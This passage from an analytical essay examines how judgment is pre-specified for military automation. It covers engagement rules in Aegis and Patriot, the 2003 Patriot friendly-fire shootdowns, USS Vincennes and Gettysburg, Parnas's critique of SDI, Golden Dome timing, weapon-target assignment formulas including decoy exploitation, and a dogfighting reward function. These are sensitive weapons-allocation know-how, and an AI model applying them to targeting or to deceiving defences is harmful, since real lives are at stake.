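Two years later, in the journal article *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) keep the same two conditions, good data and clear judgment, and argue that war may not provide them to the degree that commerce does. Their emphasis shifts from sorting tasks to the effects on the organisations and conflicts involved, and they expect uncertainty, organisational friction and chronic controversy. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a popular summary of the study in The National Interest, adds that forces relying on AI will become more complex, and that this complexity will cause delays and confusion instead of faster and more decisive operations.

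The summary also shows that logistics is not always an easy case. Its example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where just-in-time resupply could not have made up for the failure to plan for determined resistance, even if software had delivered exactly what the plan called for.

Lindsay's later article better explains why some military tasks suit automation. Full automation may be feasible, he writes, if people can specify the decision in advance ("if X then Y") and have plenty of data for telling X from not-X. Both conditions are easier to meet where an organisation has standardised the task through doctrine, procedures and shared formats. Everyone fills in the same form, which produces plenty of data, and the organisation has already settled its disagreements about what to decide.

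Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for successful machine learning. Most of them are hard to meet in war. Goals and measures of success should be clear, but war aims are often contested and keep changing. Nobody should need a detailed explanation of the decision, but a court martial may demand one. The need for some tolerance of error looks easier to satisfy, since commanders accept some mistakes, but they accept fewer in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. The function the machine learns should also change slowly. Lindsay finds this ironic for anyone who expects AI to speed up war, because the trained system becomes less reliable as war changes faster.

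Keeping a person in the decision does not necessarily leave the judgment to them. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI-enabled workflows can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. Operational pressure also encourages militaries to treat human judgment as what War on the Rocks calls a "bottleneck to remove". If software presents ten targets out of a thousand, the person who wrote the ranking made a judgment in advance that excluded the other 990, even if they thought they were only making the screen easier to read.

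### Does speed require it?

In the model, advance judgment becomes more valuable as delay becomes more harmful, but this does not establish that it is the only way to act quickly. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, come closest to arguing that machines, at least, need advance judgment to do so. All three were US Air Force officers. They divide a choice into four steps: listing the options, listing the possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each is worth. They would give the first three mostly to machines. Commanders would keep the fourth, but could build their answers into a utility function beforehand so that the system can act at machine speed.

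In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. An attack that sinks one carrier without loss then scores 1,000, as does one that sinks two carriers and loses two jets. If the commander strongly prefers one of these, the points are wrong and need adjusting. This check is useful because it exposes a preference that the commander might not have noticed, but it is hard to pass. With fixed points, losing the last jet subtracts as much as losing the first, whereas a commander may care far more about the last one if it is protecting a tanker.

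DeWees and colleagues believe that explicit trade-offs would represent a leader's values better than even the most carefully written rules of engagement. But they acknowledge that pilots do not consciously calculate utilities in the cockpit and could not reasonably be expected to. An obvious objection is that if people already make fast decisions without stated payoffs, speed can't require anyone to state them.

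Gary Klein, an American psychologist who began studying fire commanders in the 1980s, gave the best-known account of how people do this. He found that experienced commanders rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of an action that usually works on it, and imagined how it would go in that building. If they saw no problem, they gave the order; otherwise they adjusted the action or tried the next one that came to mind. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

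In the model, this kind of expertise means a much higher λ. Somebody with a 90% chance of reaching an answer in the first period gets a payoff of about 7.6 even when the penalty for delay is high, compared with 5.3 for somebody with a 50% chance. Training people is therefore an alternative to writing rules when they have at least a few seconds to respond, but it doesn't help against a threat that arrives faster than a person can react.

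The usual reply is that experts are fast because they rely on judgments made earlier. A fire commander who orders a crew out of a building within seconds decided long ago, through training and experience, that the crew's lives matter more than the building. The Red Sea captains fit this description well, since they spent their few seconds on questions of fact.

The reply shows that fast decisions depend on earlier judgments, but pre-specification also requires someone to state those judgments. Experts have never put much of their ranking into words, and they may be unable to. If every trained habit counts as pre-specification, then a good tennis player pre-specifies her returns, and the claim that speed requires pre-specification becomes true but uninteresting.

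Klein's commanders imagine an action before they order it, which gives them a chance to notice when the usual response would go badly. A written rule has no such step unless its author adds one. But people can read, test and argue about a written rule before anyone uses it, which they can't do with a captain's instincts.

Recognition isn't always reliable either. DeWees and colleagues point to decades of research on overconfidence and other biases in intuitive decisions. Experts learn to recognise situations by seeing many similar ones and finding out soon afterwards whether they were right. A city fire commander gets that experience, but a ship's captain facing a first missile attack mostly doesn't. The Navy gave too little joint training as one of the causes of USS Gettysburg's firing on American jets. Machine learning has a similar weakness, since it also needs frequent cases and clear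 feedback.

The other objection is that a machine may be able to learn a commander's preferences without anyone writing them down. Engineers could record what experienced commanders chose in thousands of exercises and train a system to predict what they would choose in a new case, which would turn judgment into a prediction problem. In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues thought this was possible only in rudimentary experiments in closed environments. That view is now dated, because developers routinely train language models on people's comparisons between answers, and some military planning software uses such models. According to an essay published by CSIS, the line between machine prediction and human judgment will become increasingly blurred.

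The reply about earlier judgments applies more directly here than it does to experts, because the recorded choices are judgments that people made earlier. Somebody also had to choose whose decisions to record, which exercises to include and whether to remove the mistakes. If the mistakes were left in, a system trained on decisions by the captain of USS Gettysburg might learn to repeat his error.

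The reply is much weaker when the new case is unlike anything in the recordings. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* notes that a machine can predict how a person would react to a truck pulling out in front only if it has data from comparable situations, and Tesla's records of people driving electric cars are a poor guide to soldiers driving tanks. Exercises have a similar limitation, because nobody dies in them and a commander may take risks there that they would refuse in combat. In an unfamiliar case, the system still produces an answer that looks like a commander's choice, even though no commander has considered anything similar.

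Trained prediction can therefore remove the need to state payoffs, at least for familiar cases, but somebody must have judged such cases before. Before deployment, developers could test how far this extends to unusual cases by comparing the system's answers with those of several commanders. If the commanders disagree widely, they share no settled judgment for the system to predict.

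## Engagement rules in air and missile defence

Armed forces have more experience of writing judgments down for machines in air defence than in any other kind of fighting. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces this work to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to SAGE, the computer network that directed the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. SAGE combined reports from many radars into tracks and highlighted the defences within range of each track, and an operator ordered the engagement. Later systems also stored conditions for deciding which tracks to shoot at, and some can fire without an operator's order.

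### From radar return to missile

Once the computer has a track, it compares the object's speed, height and heading with stored profiles to classify it, for example as an aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile. A separate system, identification friend or foe (IFF), sends a coded radio signal, and a working transponder on a friendly aircraft replies.

The engagement rule combines these. An invented rule for a ship might treat an object as a hostile missile if it is flying faster than 250 m/s and below 100 m, is on course to pass within 2 km, and has not replied to IFF. The computer ranks the tracks that meet the rule, usually by how soon each could hit and what it would hit, and pairs the most urgent one with a weapon that can reach it. Then it recommends a shot or takes one. In the US Army's Patriot system, an operator can also abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars*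 (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

Each threshold reflects a preference. Raising the height limit from 100 m to 1,000 m would catch more kinds of missile but also more aircraft, so whoever picks the number is deciding how much danger to aircraft to accept to protect the ship. Treating a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility is a similar choice, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

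That silence is weaker evidence of a missile when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Suppose that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and that missiles never reply. For every missile, there would then be 80 silent friendly aircraft. If 1% of those aircraft also meet the rule's other conditions, about 44% of the tracks that meet the whole rule are friendly. Tightening the other conditions so that only 0.1% of silent friendly aircraft meet them reduces that share to about 7%. This assumes that the tighter rule still catches every missile, which nobody can be sure of before the enemy has fired some.

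### Aegis doctrine statements

On US Navy cruisers and destroyers, the Aegis combat system connects the radar, computers and missiles. Crews call their engagement rules "doctrine statements". Each is an if-then instruction that can specify an area, a range of speeds and altitudes, an identification friend or foe (IFF) status and the ship's response. The military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* describes a function for entering such doctrine by hand, so that a crew can adjust and select its combat system's automated reactions to particular threats and surroundings.

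Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018):

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Carries out orders | Directs most steps of the engagement |
| Semi-automatic | Handles part of the engagement | Decides whether to fire |
| Automatic SM | Handles more of it | Still has to act before a missile leaves |
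| Auto-special | Fires at any track that meets the active statement | Can only stop it |

Despite its name, "Automatic SM" keeps a human in the loop. Only auto-special puts the human on the loop. The captain is responsible for which statements are active, and someone must turn a physical key before any missile can launch. Crews can prepare and test statements before reaching dangerous waters, so a ship may have one ready for a strait full of airliners and another for the open ocean.

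This puts the judgment closer to the engagement than the Phalanx gun's built-in thresholds do, because a captain knows that week's air routes and which way friendly aircraft will return. But somebody has to notice that the surroundings have changed and switch to another statement, and USS Stark's crew were still changing the mode of their gun when the missile arrived.

Another stored rule applies even when a person orders the shot. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the Gettysburg case, the cruiser's missile system automatically sends an IFF challenge before a launch and will not fire if the target returns a valid reply in Mode 5, an encrypted code that only friendly units can answer.

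### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard's designers expected it to face the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost nothing is friendly and a mistaken shot hardly matters. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, so its automatic mode came with payoffs set for different conditions.

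When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for an operator to manage each step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley argues that the apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, following the published procedures for speed and height. A Patriot battery there was watching for ballistic missiles and also had permission to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available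 worldwide and were very broad. They included the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the criteria, and the Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, got no answer and fired. Their missile hit the jet at 17,938 feet and killed both airmen instantly.

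The crew had about one minute to decide, several times what a destroyer captain in the Red Sea gets, but they had few ways to check what they were tracking. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so their only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. The jet's encrypted IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The RAF's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed, but the crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

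*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the failed transponder caused the misidentification. The British board considered it one of several factors and said the criteria should have been much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The British explanation is more useful to anyone writing rules, because transponders fail, and a rule that treats an ordinary descent with a broken transponder as an attack will eventually misidentify a friendly aircraft. According to both accounts, the crew obeyed their rules of engagement. FlightGlobal calls the operators newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence considered them fully trained, but on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.

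After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. In April a battalion's tactical director saw what seemed to be a ballistic missile and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account he only meant to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode, so his order caused them to fire. The missile was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

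The 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database says that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement adds little confirmation if they were all looking at the same kind of false track.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a similar view of responsibility in general, treating brittleness as a design problem that operators inherit. The standby arrangement also shows how easily a human checkpoint can fail. It added a step without changing the system's logic, and under pressure the person in charge of that step misjudged what it did.

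The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, immediately took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each battery then needed permission for every shot, and Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get it. CNAS (2026) regards this loss of trust as worse for the campaign than the shootdowns, since it effectively took Patriot out of the war. The batteries did not fire again, and luckily no more missiles came.

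In the longer term, the Army added oversight to the firing decision, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British board's reviewer asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for better IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft and a protocol that gives operators more control. Hawley accepts the need for oversight but doubts that people can provide it reliably, since they are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within a minute. In 2017 he wrote that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

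Automatic mode did have some value. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles did any damage. In all, Patriot fired on eleven supposed missiles, but two were friendly aircraft. Hawley himself thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary against a large salvo. The trouble in 2003 was that commanders used settings meant for a heavy missile attack when the sky was full of their own aircraft.

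### USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, an Aegis cruiser had shot down an airliner even though the ship's computers held the correct data. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

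The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the ship's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members remembered a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and some had reported the aircraft descending towards them. The military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left his IFF equipment set to the range of the airfield. The investigators found no data to support the reported descent. They thought that stress and fixation on the task had led people to distort what they were reading without realising it.

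The captain, Will Rogers, had a little under four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was in a gun battle at the same time. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had roughly as long and judged the same aircraft harmless, so lack of time alone doesn't explain the error.

This is probably the best historical argument for settling such decisions beforehand. A doctrine statement that required a descending path and no civilian code would not have led the ship to fire, since neither condition was met. The rule would also have applied in the same way whether or not there were gunboats nearby. But the officer who wrote it would have had to decide whether to believe a civilian code, knowing that a fighter could send one too and that intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas. An officer worried enough by those reports might have told the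 system to disregard the code.

The Tornado and airliner cases also call for different remedies. In Kuwait, people accepted a machine's wrong classification, whereas in the Gulf they replaced a machine's correct readings with wrong ones. Either adding or removing human control would have fixed one case and might have made the other worse.

### USS Gettysburg

When the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group one night, its IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.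 An early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

Even so, the captain had enough information to make the right decision. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jets appeared as "unknown" despite multiple data points showing that they were friendly. According to Air Force Times, people on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. They had not taken part in planning that day's strikes, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Whether an unknown object heading for the carrier looks like an attack or a landing depends on whether anyone is expecting a friendly aircraft.

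The Mode 5 check should have prevented the launch. If the system worked as Station HYPO describes, no valid reply can have registered, and a faulty IFF system would explain why. The check stops a shot only when a reply arrives, so when the equipment breaks, the protection is lost without anyone noticing. Designers could make the system hold fire, or at least warn the captain, whenever its own IFF fails a self-test. But that would put the ship at greater risk during a missile attack. Choosing between that risk and the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft is a matter of payoffs, and the choice can be made in peacetime.

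The same difficulty arose when friendly fire destroyed three US F-15s over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* left open whether a Kuwaiti jet or a Patriot battery fired, and whether the aircraft failed to answer or the crew and software failed to recognise the answer.

Gettysburg launched its two missiles within about a minute, but stopping took longer. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire, "Bittersweet", is the kind of pre-specified signal that ought to help here, but it came too late. A rule that any such call freezes all launches until the captain lifts the freeze would be quick to apply, although an enemy who could imitate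 the call could stop the ship from firing.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to problems with training and teamwork and does not mention the equipment. But officers who briefed reporters told The War Zone that the IFF fault was a software problem on ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct Aegis deficiencies. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Sustained combat was still exposing faults like this four decades after Aegis first went to sea in 1983.

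### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It was to use space-based weapons, and its supporters justified automation on the grounds that the system would have to decide quickly. David Parnas, a leading software engineer, sat on the panel advising on its battle-management computing. He resigned in 1985 and published his reasons.

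Lindsay explains in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that programmers of fire-control software use assumptions about the enemy's weapons to decide how the computer should recognise a target, how often it should take readings and which signals it should discard as noise. The Soviet Union could change some of its weapons' characteristics on the day of battle and add decoys that nobody had seen before. The software would then contain "subtle but fatal errors". Programmers could not find these beforehand through realistic testing, because that would require a nuclear attack.

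Parnas also thought that people could not foresee all the ways the parts of such a system would interact. He observed that military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use. The Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, so the software would have to work the first time.

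His objection would apply even if computers were fast enough and the programmers were perfect and had unlimited money. They would still have to write rules for an attack designed by someone who wants those rules to fail.

The best-known reply came from the Eastport Study Group, which advised the SDI organisation and reported at the end of 1985. It agreed that a tightly centralised system was a bad idea and proposed many loosely connected parts that could fight without central direction. This would limit the damage from an error in one part and let engineers test the parts separately. Parnas answered that the parts would still have to share data to tell warheads from decoys, and that dividing up the software doesn't reduce the number of assumptions in it.

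Other defenders of the programme pointed to the telephone network, a huge real-time system that worked very well. But the network had been built up and repaired over years of daily use, and nobody was trying to defeat the whole of it in half an hour. A better reply was that a shield need not be perfect, because even one that let some missiles through would make an attacker less confident. That lowers the standard the software has to meet, but a president still wouldn't know how many missiles would get through. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a conclusion close to Parnas's: there was a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

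In 1988, the Defense Science Board's *Report of the Strategic Defense Milestone Panel* recommended building the shield in steps instead of all at once. The panel gave technical, budgetary, political and arms-control reasons. It was not answering Parnas, but its advice bears on his argument because engineers can learn from each step, though they still can't learn how an enemy will behave in an all-out attack.

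Patriot's record in 1991 supports his point about the value of repairing software in use. A timing error in its software grew the longer the computer ran without a restart, and on 25 February a battery failed to engage a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The corrected software reached the battery the next day. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses this case to argue that accidents are more likely when developers hear from military operators only in final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. In a longer war, a correction that arrives a day late still helps against later attacks, but a failure of SDI would have left no time for a correction.

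Parnas's argument is therefore much weaker for defences that fight often. More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting in and around the Red Sea, and officers there praised how quickly contractors corrected the software. The argument remains strong for a system that might be seriously used only once.

### Golden Dome and boost-phase interception

Golden Dome, the current US programme for a national missile shield, faces this problem again. President Donald Trump's order of January 2025 called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile in its boost phase, while its rocket is still burning. The missile is easy to find in this phase because the burning rocket is bright, and it has not yet released any warheads or decoys, which removes one of Parnas's unknowns. But a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for only about three minutes.

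A simple calculation shows what a human decision would cost. Suppose that the rocket burns for 180 seconds, that sensors need 45 seconds to detect it and form a track, and that interceptors fly at a constant average speed. The remaining 135 seconds are for deciding and flying. An interceptor's reach is proportional to its flying time, and the area it can cover is proportional to the square of its reach. The number of interceptors needed in orbit, so that one is always close enough, therefore grows roughly as:

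Relative number of interceptors ≈ (135 / flying time)²

| Time to decide | Burn time | Flying time left | Relative number of interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 180 s | 135 s | 1 |
| 15 s | 180 s | 120 s | 1.3 |
| 30 s | 180 s | 105 s | 1.7 |
| 60 s | 180 s | 75 s | 3.2 |
| 0 s | 130 s | 85 s | 2.5 |
| 30 s | 130 s | 55 s | 6.0 |

The figures are illustrative, and real interceptors need time to accelerate, so each second of decision time would require more interceptors than shown. Within limits, a government could gain decision time by buying more satellites. Giving a person 30 seconds to decide would require about two-thirds more interceptors in the first case, so leaving the person out is partly a choice about money. The last two rows show how an enemy could respond with a missile that burns out 50 seconds sooner. The defence would then need more than twice as many interceptors even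 with no human decision, and allowing 30 seconds for one would add far more interceptors than in the first case.

It is also unclear what a person would do with 30 seconds. A launch may be an attack, a test or a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts, and in the first minute the sensors can't reliably show where it is going. Firing at nothing would waste an interceptor and do little harm. Destroying another country's space launch might start the war that the shield was built to prevent, while a nuclear missile that got through might destroy a city. Nobody can weigh those outcomes properly in half a minute, so people have to do most of the weighing in advance, whether or not someone must approve the shot.

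People could instead exercise their judgment when they set the conditions for switching the system on. A president or commander might authorise boost-phase fire only during a declared alert, against launches from certain areas, and where no government has given notice of a launch. These conditions would be a doctrine statement on a national scale. They are easier to write for North Korea, which launches few rockets, than for Russia or China, which launch many. People could take hours to decide whether to raise the alert. But this could go wrong as it did with the launchers in 2003, because an official who orders an alert as a precaution may not realise that it also authorises the system to fire.

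The official text on human authority is the Department of Defense's general directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which has no special rule for Golden Dome. It calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions, but it does not require a human in the loop. It exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An orbital shield over a whole country does not obviously count as that kind of local defence. If the shield can choose its own targets, it would probably need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless the update to the directive ordered in June 2026 changes this.

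The U.S. Department of Defense also requires realistic testing of such weapons. Golden Dome's engineers can launch target missiles, one or a few at a time, and correct the software after each attempt, which SDI never managed to do. They can't run the test that Parnas said was impossible, against a large salvo designed by an enemy who has studied the interceptors.

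## Numerical objectives for allocating interceptors and training AI pilots

An engagement rule determines whether a weapon may shoot at a track. If several missiles arrive together and interceptors are scarce, somebody must also decide how many interceptors to assign to each missile, which a yes-or-no rule can't do. To allocate them, air defenders can use an objective function, a formula whose result a computer tries to maximize or minimize. Engineers use a related kind, called a reward function, to train software to fly a fighter. People choose the numbers in both functions by judging what outcomes are worth.

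### The weapon-target assignment problem

Mathematicians have worked on sharing out weapons since the 1950s, under the name of the weapon-target assignment problem. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) traces it to a formula for attackers, which minimised the value of the enemy targets likely to survive. Later versions put values on the assets a defender wants to protect. In that form, the computer looks for the assignment with the smallest expected loss:

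Expected loss = Σ V × Π (1 − p)

For each incoming threat, V is the value at risk if it gets through, and p is the chance that a given interceptor destroys it. The product Π multiplies the miss chances of all the interceptors assigned to that threat, which gives the chance that they all miss. The sum Σ adds the results for every threat. A threat with no interceptors assigned counts at its full value.

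Suppose one missile is heading for asset A, worth 10, and another for asset B, worth 4. The defender has three interceptors, each with a 70% chance of destroying its target.

| Interceptors for A | Interceptors for B | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 4 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.11 |

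The best choice is to send two interceptors to A and one to B. The first interceptor sent to A reduces the expected loss by 7, the second by 2.1 and the third by 0.63, while the first sent to B reduces it by 2.8. Each extra interceptor sent to the same target adds less because it matters only if the others miss.

Once A is worth more than about 11 times as much as B, a third interceptor at A saves more than a first one at B, and the formula leaves B undefended. This threshold is 1/(1 − p)², so it rises steeply with the interceptors' effectiveness, from 4 at p = 0.5 to 100 at p = 0.9. If A is worth five times as much as B, lowering the estimate of p from 0.7 to 0.5 after some poor tests moves B's only interceptor to A, even though nobody has reconsidered what B is worth.

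The formula also assumes that interceptors miss independently. Suppose instead that half of all misses have a shared cause, such as a bad radar track, that makes every interceptor miss. A second interceptor at A then saves about 1.2 instead of 2.1.

A computer can solve a case like this one by assigning each interceptor in turn to the threat where it saves the most. With many types of weapon, the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to find the best assignment quickly as the numbers of weapons and threats grow, so engineers settle for a good assignment that the computer can find in time.

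### Who sets the values

In US joint doctrine, the values start as a ranking. Planners draw up a critical asset list of what most needs protecting, such as ports, airfields, headquarters and cities. They rank the assets by importance to the operation, vulnerability and threat, and the joint force commander approves the list. There are usually too few defences to cover everything on it, so a shorter defended asset list contains what the available forces will protect. The order can change between phases of an operation. For example, a port matters more while troops are unloading there than after they have left.

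The formula needs more than a ranking, which puts A ahead of B without showing whether A is worth twice as much or twenty times as much. In the example, the commander doesn't need an exact ratio, because every ratio between 1 and about 11 leads to the same assignment. The commander only has to decide whether A is so important that B should get no interceptors. With dozens of assets and few interceptors, many more such comparisons matter.

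DeWees and colleagues want commanders to assign point values to carriers and fighters, and suggest that developers show them hypothetical but realistic choices. For example, a commander might be asked whether to leave B without an interceptor to raise A's chance of survival from 91% to about 97%. A commander who refuses has shown, without naming a number, that they value A at less than 11 times B. DeWees and colleagues also want commanders to be able to adjust the values themselves, and warn that people will go back to simpler tools if this is awkward.

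Someone has to choose the objective as well as the values. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) analyses three alternatives to the usual objective: clearing all the threats in the shortest expected time, maximising the chance of neutralising every threat before a deadline, and completing as many effective assignments as possible before that deadline. In the example, sending two interceptors to A and one to B stops both missiles about 64% of the time, as does sending one to A and two to B. A commander who cares only about stopping both has no reason to prefer either allocation, even though sending two to A is clearly better under the usual objective. Caring only about stopping every missile would make sense if a single nuclear warhead getting through would be a disaster wherever it landed, but it is a poor objective for defending a runway and a fuel dump.

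### Keeping interceptors for later

When only these two missiles are considered, the formula always assigns every interceptor, because even a fifth or sixth reduces the expected loss a little. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons fired as a second objective, so planners can see the best result for each level of spending. In the example, the expected loss falls from 14 with no interceptors to 7 with one, 4.2 with two, 2.1 with three and 1.3 with four. Somebody has to state what an interceptor is worth before the formula can be used to select one of these options.

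Much of an interceptor's value comes from what it might do later. Suppose a third missile, aimed at asset C, may arrive after the launchers would otherwise be empty. C is also worth 10. Keeping one interceptor for that missile means sending only one to A, which adds 2.1 to the expected loss now. If the third missile comes, the reserved interceptor reduces the expected loss by 7. Holding one back is worthwhile if the chance of a third missile is above 30%. If half of all misses have a shared cause, a second interceptor at A prevents less loss, and the threshold falls to about 18%.

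A defender with enough time can fire one interceptor at each missile, check the results, and use the third only if a missile is still coming. This reduces the expected loss to about 1.5, compared with 2.1 for firing all three at once, and leaves the third interceptor unused about half the time. A ship that detects a supersonic missile at the horizon may not have time to check the results, so it has to commit all its interceptors based on the first estimate. Time pressure can therefore increase the expected loss even if the values are right and the computer responds instantly.

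Some newer methods reassign interceptors during the attack. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to do this. Its scheme can send several interceptors at one target and ignore decoys it ranks as low priority. Ignoring decoys saves interceptors, provided the system identifies them correctly.

### An enemy who knows the values

An enemy who can guess the values can also work out the assignment. If the enemy fires a real missile at B and a convincing decoy at A, the formula assigns two interceptors to the decoy and one to the missile, leaving an expected loss of 1.2 at B. A defender who recognised the decoy would have sent all three interceptors against the missile, reducing the expected loss to about 0.1. The more A is worth to the defender, the more interceptors a cheap decoy aimed at it can draw away from real threats.

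One remedy is to choose at random which asset to defend. Suppose a battery has one interceptor and can cover either A or B, but not both, and the enemy has one missile. If the battery always covers A, the enemy does best by attacking B, where the expected loss is 4, compared with 3 at A. If the battery covers A on 90% of days, chosen at random, and B on the rest, the expected loss is about 3.7 whichever asset the enemy attacks. But the commander would have to leave the more valuable asset uncovered one day in ten, and explain that choice if the attack came on such a day.

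*Distributed Marginal Return* cites work that models the placement of missile batteries as a three-level game in which the defender tries to anticipate the attacker's strategy. This approach is more realistic than a fixed list of threats, but it requires the enemy's values as well as the defender's, and the defender can only guess the enemy's. For example, an enemy who wants to frighten a population may prefer B to A for reasons that are not on the defender's list.

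### A reward function for air combat

In weapon-target assignment, an officer can change V and see the recommended assignment change. A reward function affects decisions less directly. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator, and the reward function adds or subtracts points for the results. Over many attempts, the agent learns a policy, a way of choosing actions that tends to earn a high total. The policy then flies the aircraft, and changing a value in the reward function means training the policy again.

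*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reward function of an agent that Lockheed Martin built for a contest in simulated dogfights. An agent did damage by pointing its aircraft's nose almost exactly at its opponent from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Damage per second rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it went below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

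An untrained agent would almost never get into a firing position by chance, so it would have no points to learn from. The engineers therefore added smaller rewards for steps on the way, a technique called reward shaping. One policy, called "control zone", learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its reward at each step, with 50 steps a second, was the sum of these terms:

| Term | Points gained or lost |
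|---|---|
| Relative position | Up to +1 for being directly behind the opponent and pointing at it; down to −1 for being in front of its nose |
| Closure | A gain for approaching from behind; a loss if the opponent does so |
| Own gun | Up to +3 for aiming within about 1 degree at a suitable range |
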